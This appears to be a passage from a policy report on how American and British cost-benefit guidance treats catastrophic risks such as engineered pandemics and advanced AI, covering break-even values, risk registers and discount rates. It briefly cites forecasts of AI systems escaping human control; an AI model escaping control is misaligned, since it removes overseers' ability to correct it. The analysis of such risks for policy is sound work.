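These are absolute reductions in yearly probability. If attacks on this scale would otherwise happen once in 50 years, their yearly probability is 2%, and no rule can lower that by 3.6 percentage points. The standards would therefore fail the break-even test if only immediate losses are counted. If the wider losses are counted, they pass if they stop about 31% of the attacks. Whether licences could do that depends on how many attackers would need a false one and how many of those would find another way, and the break-even figure does not estimate either number.

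### The dispute over the missing estimate

In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that an agency that approves a rule after a break-even analysis must have had some estimate of the benefits in mind, because it concluded that they exceed the break-even value. Break-even analysis lets the agency keep that estimate private, so nobody can criticise it or compare it with the estimate behind the next rule. Masur and Posner would rather have agencies publish a rough guess and improve it as they learn.

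Sunstein, who once ran OMB's regulatory office, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits precisely often still has some information about them, such as a lower limit or figures from a similar case. If the lower limit is above the break-even value, the agency can approve the rule without a precise estimate, which would only give a false impression of knowledge.

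This defence applies to only some programmes to prevent catastrophes. The vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues studied would pay for themselves even if pandemics were a tenth as frequent as they assume. The historical record gives good grounds for thinking that pandemics are more frequent than that, so the break-even value is enough to show that the factories are worth building. There was no comparable lower limit for the licence standards, and there is none for research on AI safety, where it is debatable whether some measures help or harm.

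Masur and Posner's proposal would also protect against a mistake in using break-even values, because officials would have to write down a distribution of possible risk reductions. A programme passes if its average reduction exceeds the break-even value, even if it will probably achieve less. Suppose a programme needs to lower a risk by 0.6 points, and has a 30% chance of lowering it by 3 points and a 70% chance of doing nothing. Its average effect is 0.9 points, so it passes. An official who saw only the break-even value may reject it because it will probably fall short. Much research on preventing catastrophes may be like this, likely to fail but with a large enough effect if it succeeds to pass on average.

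In 2023, OMB cited Sunstein's article and warned agencies not to suggest that a break-even result makes it certain whether net benefits are positive or negative. An agency could satisfy both sides by publishing the break-even value along with its best estimate and the reasons for that estimate.

### A DNA screening rule

Federal analysts have little precedent for applying this guidance to engineered pandemics. If an agency drafted a binding rule on DNA screening that cost $100 million a year, it could start with the forecasts already described. Under the 2003 text, its main analysis would count only American deaths, about 4% of the total. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the American deaths would be valued at about $57 billion in an epidemic that killed 100,000 people worldwide, and at $1.4 trillion in one that killed 2.5 million.

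The table uses OMB's method for two unknowns. It shows what share of the risk the rule would have to remove to break even.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic without the rule | 100,000 deaths worldwide | 2.5 million deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cannot break even | 7% |
| 0.3% (experts' median for 2028) | 59% | 2.3% |
| 1.5% (experts' median if AI matches top virologists) | 12% | 0.5% |

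With the larger epidemics, the rule passes at any of these baselines if screening stops one attack in 14. An agency could defend that rate with evidence about screening, for example by placing test orders and counting how many suppliers catch them. It would also have to allow for attackers who avoid the companies that screen. With the smaller epidemics, the result depends on the baseline, so the agency would again have to defend experts' forecasts.

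Such a rule would probably survive OMB review because the agency would be using expert judgement where no data can fill the gap, showing the full range, and stating which inputs determine the result. Under A-4, agencies should disclose and justify their assumptions, but their probabilities don't have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

A-4 normally does not apply to a rule whose effects on the economy, including its benefits, stay below $100 million a year. A very cheap rule might therefore not need this analysis. However, the expected benefit of preventing epidemics could be well above or well below $100 million, so the agency needs a rough version of the analysis to find out whether it must do the full one.

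### A rule on AI models

A rule that stopped companies from publishing their most advanced AI models could easily cost more than $1 billion a year, and the 2003 text requires a formal probability analysis above that threshold. The agency would have to produce a probability distribution for the reduction in risk. It could not rely on the qualifier "when feasible and appropriate", which OMB added in 2023 and has since withdrawn. The forecasting survey covered such a ban only as part of a package, so the agency would need a new elicitation on the ban alone.

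Whether benefits to foreigners count could decide the result. The benefits could justify spending up to $28 billion a year on the survey's whole package if everyone in the world counted, and up to $12 billion if only Americans did. At a cost of $15 billion a year, the package would pass under the 2023 approach but fail in the main analysis under the 2003 text.

Some of the costs would also be unquantified. OMB gave the example of permit requirements that slow innovation, whose cost may be large but is hard to express in money. A ban on publishing models would have similar costs, since nobody knows what researchers would have done with them. The break-even calculation would then have unknowns in both the benefits and the costs. A reviewer should object if an agency puts a generous number on the catastrophe but only describes the lost research in words.

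The same ban might also protect against AI systems that escape human control. For that risk, the agency would rely on estimates such as the 20% and 0.12% that two groups of forecasters gave for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The guidance would let it present both as scenarios. But the two groups also disagree about how AI systems will behave, so they might not even agree on whether the ban would help. An agency would do better to justify the rule by the epidemic risk, where it can at least test parts of the chain, and describe the protection against AI systems as an unquantified benefit.

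### Spending and deregulation

For a spending programme, the reinstated A-94 calls for expected values, in which each outcome is weighted by its probability. Analysts may add a worst case if they explain why. An agency that proposed $10 billion for AI safety research would therefore need to state an average reduction in risk, a number that Jones could only assume, as could Shulman and Thornley. A budget office could still calculate how much the programme would have to reduce risk to break even. Congress decides on the funding and does not have to follow the analysis.

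Executive Order 14192 also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one, regardless of the new rule's benefits. The order exempts rules for national security and homeland security functions, which might cover some biosecurity measures but perhaps not a health or consumer safety rule on AI. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) still requires agencies to find that benefits justify costs, whether they are adding or removing rules.

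A later OMB memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, speeds up the removal of rules and may weaken that symmetry. Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* quotes the memo's presumption that deregulatory actions do not trigger certain "substantive analytic requirements". The main duty under Executive Order 12866 probably still applies, because a presumption about other requirements does not repeal it. But if agencies read the memo broadly, they could repeal a safeguard, such as a screening rule they had to show removed 2.3% of the risk of an epidemic, without estimating how much risk the repeal adds.

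## What United Kingdom guidance allows

Unlike their American counterparts, British officials use a single manual, the Green Book, for both regulations and spending. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, requires departments to follow it when they propose significant public spending, and they should also use it to assess new regulations. The February 2026 version therefore applies to both a reserve of vaccine factories and a rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers.

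Analysts using the Green Book estimate a proposal's value to UK residents, who make up about 0.8% of the world's population, so British benefits alone will rarely justify an expensive programme against a global catastrophe. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would avoid an average of 850 to 21,000 deaths a year worldwide, depending on the size of the epidemic, but only about 7 to 170 of them would be British. At a round £2 million per death avoided, the safeguards would be worth between £14 million and £340 million a year to Britain, and only if the other major economies took part.

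### Objectives and optimism

Departments have to set measurable objectives for a proposal, and an option that fails to meet them cannot count as value for money. "Lower the ten-year risk of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points" is a precise objective, but nobody could observe whether a programme had achieved it. A department would need a more immediate target, such as catching 95% of suspicious DNA orders in a test. Its "theory of change", the part of the appraisal that describes how a proposal produces its results, would then explain how meeting that target lowers the risk. An analyst could satisfy this requirement with a diagram and a few paragraphs, but a benefit-cost calculation also needs an estimate of how much the risk falls when the target is met.

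Because appraisals tend to be too optimistic, analysts must also raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, which the Green Book calls adjusting for optimism bias. For a new railway, they can base the adjustment on how far earlier railways overran their budgets. There is no comparable set of finished catastrophe programmes with known effects on risk, so analysts would have to judge the size of the adjustment themselves. Their choice could easily determine whether a programme's benefits exceed its costs. The $5 billion programme in the invented country breaks even at a reduction of 0.056 points, so halving the assumed 0.1 points would push its benefits below its costs.

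### Probabilities and tail risks

The Green Book lets analysts use expected values but warns that probability estimates are often subjective. It also tells them to consider tail risks "proportionately". Tail risks are unlikely events with very large effects, and the Green Book gives a pandemic as an example.

Most projects need only a brief treatment of catastrophic risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that would halve a railway's passengers for a year. The expected loss is 1% of passengers a year, which hardly affects the case for building the line. For a programme to prevent pandemics, avoiding that event is the entire benefit, so a proportionate analysis has to examine its probability in detail.

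The general rule is that the effort put into a proposal should match its "scale, cost, complexity and risk". These criteria can conflict. For example, a DNA screening scheme might cost a few million pounds but affect the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people. An official who looked mainly at the cost would ask for very little analysis.

The Green Book has no equivalent of the American requirement for a formal probability analysis above a billion-dollar threshold, and no rule for combining the estimates of experts who disagree. The cross-government *Uncertainty Toolkit for Analysts in Government* covers ways to get estimates from experts, but only as good-practice advice. A British analyst, like an American one, is therefore free to use either the mean or the median of the experts' estimates, even when the two differ tenfold.

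### The National Risk Register

The government publishes its own likelihoods for some catastrophes in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike the country. For each emergency, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate its likelihood. The 2023 edition sorts these likelihoods into five bands.

| Band | Chance of the scenario |
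|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials estimate the chance that an accident or natural hazard will occur in the next five years, using data, models and expert judgement. For deliberate attacks, they estimate the chance over two years, considering attackers' intentions and capabilities and the vulnerability of their targets. An analyst comparing an attack with a natural hazard first has to convert both chances to the same period.

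In the 2023 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. Officials put its probability over five years in the 5–25% band, or 1.0% to 5.6% a year. The band is too wide to settle many spending decisions. A programme that removed a tenth of this risk would avoid between 4,200 and 21,000 deaths on average over the five years. At £2 million per death avoided, the benefit is between £8 billion and £42 billion, so a £20 billion programme could pass or fail a benefit-cost test depending on where in the band the probability lies.

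The scenario also assumes that nobody slows the spread of the disease, which would kill about 1.2% of the population. Madhav and colleagues' simulations, in which governments do respond, give a 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity, slightly below the bottom of the register's likelihood band. A department that took both the deaths and the likelihood from the register would credit a new programme with saving people whom existing plans would already save. Officials designed the scenario to test whether emergency services could cope, and it makes a poor baseline without adjustment.

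The 2023 edition gives no likelihood for an AI catastrophe. It discusses AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that gradually does damage, rather than as an emergency assigned to a likelihood band. A five-year estimate would leave out most of the danger that forecasters describe. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, which would fall in the second-lowest band, and at 12% by 2100.

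### National security and switching values

Analysts should put a money value on a proposal's effects where they can and describe the rest. The Green Book treats effects on national security as generally impossible to value in money. An attack with an engineered pathogen is partly a security matter, but it would also cause deaths and economic losses, which analysts routinely value. They could put figures on those and describe only the remaining effects, such as damage to the country's ability to defend itself. If they instead classed the whole attack as a security matter, most of the benefit of preventing it would not be valued in money.

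When the benefits have no money value, analysts can use cost-effectiveness analysis. Suppose one screening scheme costs £100 million and lowers the chance of an attack by 0.02 percentage points, while another costs £300 million and lowers it by 0.03. The first costs £50 million per 0.01 points and the second £100 million. Choosing the second over the first lowers the chance by another 0.01 points for an extra £200 million. The department can't tell from this comparison whether any of these prices is worth paying. Analysts avoid having to put a money value on the benefits, but they still have to estimate how far each scheme lowers the risk.

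Analysts must also calculate switching values (break-even values), which the Green Book defines as the values at which an option stops being value for money. A switching value need not be the point where benefits equal costs, because officials also weigh effects that have no money value. In *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, HM Treasury says it will not endorse any threshold for the benefit-cost ratio and accepts that a ratio below one is not automatically poor value.

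For example, a biosecurity programme might cost £500 million and bring £350 million of ordinary health benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.7. Officials could still approve it if they thought its protection against an engineered pandemic was worth at least £150 million. If such a pandemic would cost the country £1 trillion, the programme would have to lower its probability by at least 0.015 percentage points. Unless officials publish that figure, they can use the same discretion to approve programmes that do nothing to reduce the risk.

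### Catastrophic risk in the discount rate

The Treasury has also built a probability of catastrophe into the discount rate, where it affects every appraisal. Until October 2026, the standard rate was 3.5% a year for benefits up to 30 years away. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, give the formula behind it:

r = δ + μg + L

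The first term, δ, is 0.5% and reflects a simple preference for having things sooner. The second, μg, allows for people becoming richer. The expected growth in consumption per person, g, is 2% a year, and μ, which the Treasury set at 1, is the same measure as η in Weitzman's theorem. The last term, L, adds 1% for "catastrophic risk". The total is 3.5%, but for health benefits the Treasury left out the growth term and used 1.5%.

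L makes sense for an ordinary project. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year of making a new road useless, the road's expected benefits shrink by 1% a year. But a prevention programme may have benefits only because a disaster would otherwise happen. L lowers the value of those benefits too, by about 9% if they are ten years away and 25% if they are thirty.

If officials came to believe the world was more dangerous and raised L from 1% to 2%, the present value of a £1,000 benefit in 30 years would fall from £356 to £267. The greater danger would make prevention look less worthwhile unless the analyst also raised the baseline probability in the appraisal.

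Some discounting for catastrophe is right even for programmes that reduce catastrophic risk. A vaccine factory is worth nothing if a nuclear war destroys it before the pandemic arrives. But analysts cannot separate the risks a programme reduces from those that would ruin it. According to Freeman and Groom, L, the 1% catastrophe term in the discount rate, combines existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. By most estimates, existential risk can't account for all of L. A 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century, whereas Ord's estimate of 17% per century is about 0.19% a year, or a fifth of L.

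### A lower rate for social insurance

In their June 2026 recommendations, Freeman and Groom kept L at 1% for standard projects but gave it a different meaning. Most public projects bring larger benefits when the economy is doing well. A railway, for instance, carries more passengers in a boom. Because people are richer at those times and need the benefits less, the reviewers apply a higher discount rate to them.

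Programmes such as pandemic preparedness bring little benefit in most years and a great deal when society is in serious trouble. Freeman and Groom call these social insurance projects and recommend setting L at −0.5% for them. They also lower the rest of the discount rate, partly because the possibility of a severe downturn justifies saving more for the future.

| Component | Old rate | Standard projects | Social insurance projects |
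|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for sooner (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth in consumption (μ × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% | 1.875% |
| Possibility of rare disasters | 0 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Adjustment to fit other evidence | – | +0.125% | +0.125% |
| L | 1% | 1% | −0.5% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The adjustment in the fourth row brings the rate before L to a round 2%. The reviewers compared that figure with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, other countries' guidance and a survey of people with an interest in the question. They recommend lower rates after 30 years. For social insurance projects, the rate would be 1% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125.

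With μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved. This is a sound reason to value pandemic preparedness more highly, but a discount rate is a crude way to do it, because its effect depends on when the disaster comes rather than how bad it is. If a pandemic cut consumption by 20%, an extra pound would be worth about 32% more than usual, whether the pandemic struck next year or in 30 years. Lowering the rate from 2%, its value before L, to 1.5% adds only 0.5% to the value of a benefit due next year but 16% to one due in 30 years, so this method undervalues protection against disasters that come soon.

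Freeman and Groom note that analysts can get the same result by adjusting the benefits, which would be more accurate for near-term dangers. But the adjustment should probably be smaller for lives than for money. If people's willingness to pay for safety falls in proportion to their incomes, a 20% fall in consumption raises the social value of saving a life by only about 6%. This matters because deaths make up about three quarters of expected pandemic losses in Glennerster and colleagues' model.

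The review would also end the separate discount rate for health. Analysts would convert health benefits into money in the year they occur, then discount them like any other benefit. The reviewers suggest that the money value of health could rise by about 2% a year by default, which would leave the results for ordinary health projects roughly unchanged. In a social insurance project, that growth would exceed the 1.5% discount rate, so a life saved in 30 years would count for 16% more than one saved today. If health values rose by 1.5% a year, the review's forecast for consumption growth, the two lives would count equally. Freeman and Groom want further research on how fast the value of health should rise. The estimated benefits of a pandemic programme that lasts for decades would depend on that rate.

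### The rate now in force

In September 2026, the Treasury said it would cut the standard rate to 3%, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). Its stated aim was to assess transport, housing and similar projects more fairly. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the change in the Budget on 28 October, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

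The rate for standard projects is therefore 3%. Since ministers did not accept every recommendation in full, an analyst appraising a pandemic programme should check the October guidance before using 1.5%. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Discount rate | Value today of £1,000 due in 10 years | Value today of £1,000 due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (old standard rate) | £709 | £356 |
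| 3% (current standard rate) | £744 | £412 |
| 1.5% (recommended for social insurance) | £862 | £640 |

The Treasury's cut in the discount rate to 3% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by 5% and of one thirty years away by 16%. A further cut to 1.5% would raise these values by another 16% and 55%, respectively.

The lower rate can change a decision when the benefits are distant. Suppose the invented country's $5 billion programme took 30 years to produce its $12 billion benefit. That benefit would be worth $4.3 billion today at 3.5%, $4.9 billion at 3% and $7.7 billion at 1.5%, so it would exceed the programme's cost only at 1.5%. Counting only people alive now would reduce all three figures, because some of them will have died by then. When the benefits come within ten years, the rate matters much less than the baseline. The superforecasters' and experts' baselines for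 engineered pathogens differ about fourfold, while the highest and lowest values in the ten-year column differ by 22%.

It is unclear whether AI safety would qualify for the lower rate. Freeman and Groom's examples are pandemics, terrorism and war, and a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its programme would bring the most benefit during an acute economic decline. A project to protect power stations from AI-assisted cyberattacks could probably meet that test. Research to keep advanced AI under human control is a harder case, because AI might make the country richer until the disaster, and after an extinction no poorer society would remain for the extra money to help. The department could still argue that the programme guards against a severe risk to society as a whole, but it would need a different argument from the one behind the 1.5% rate.
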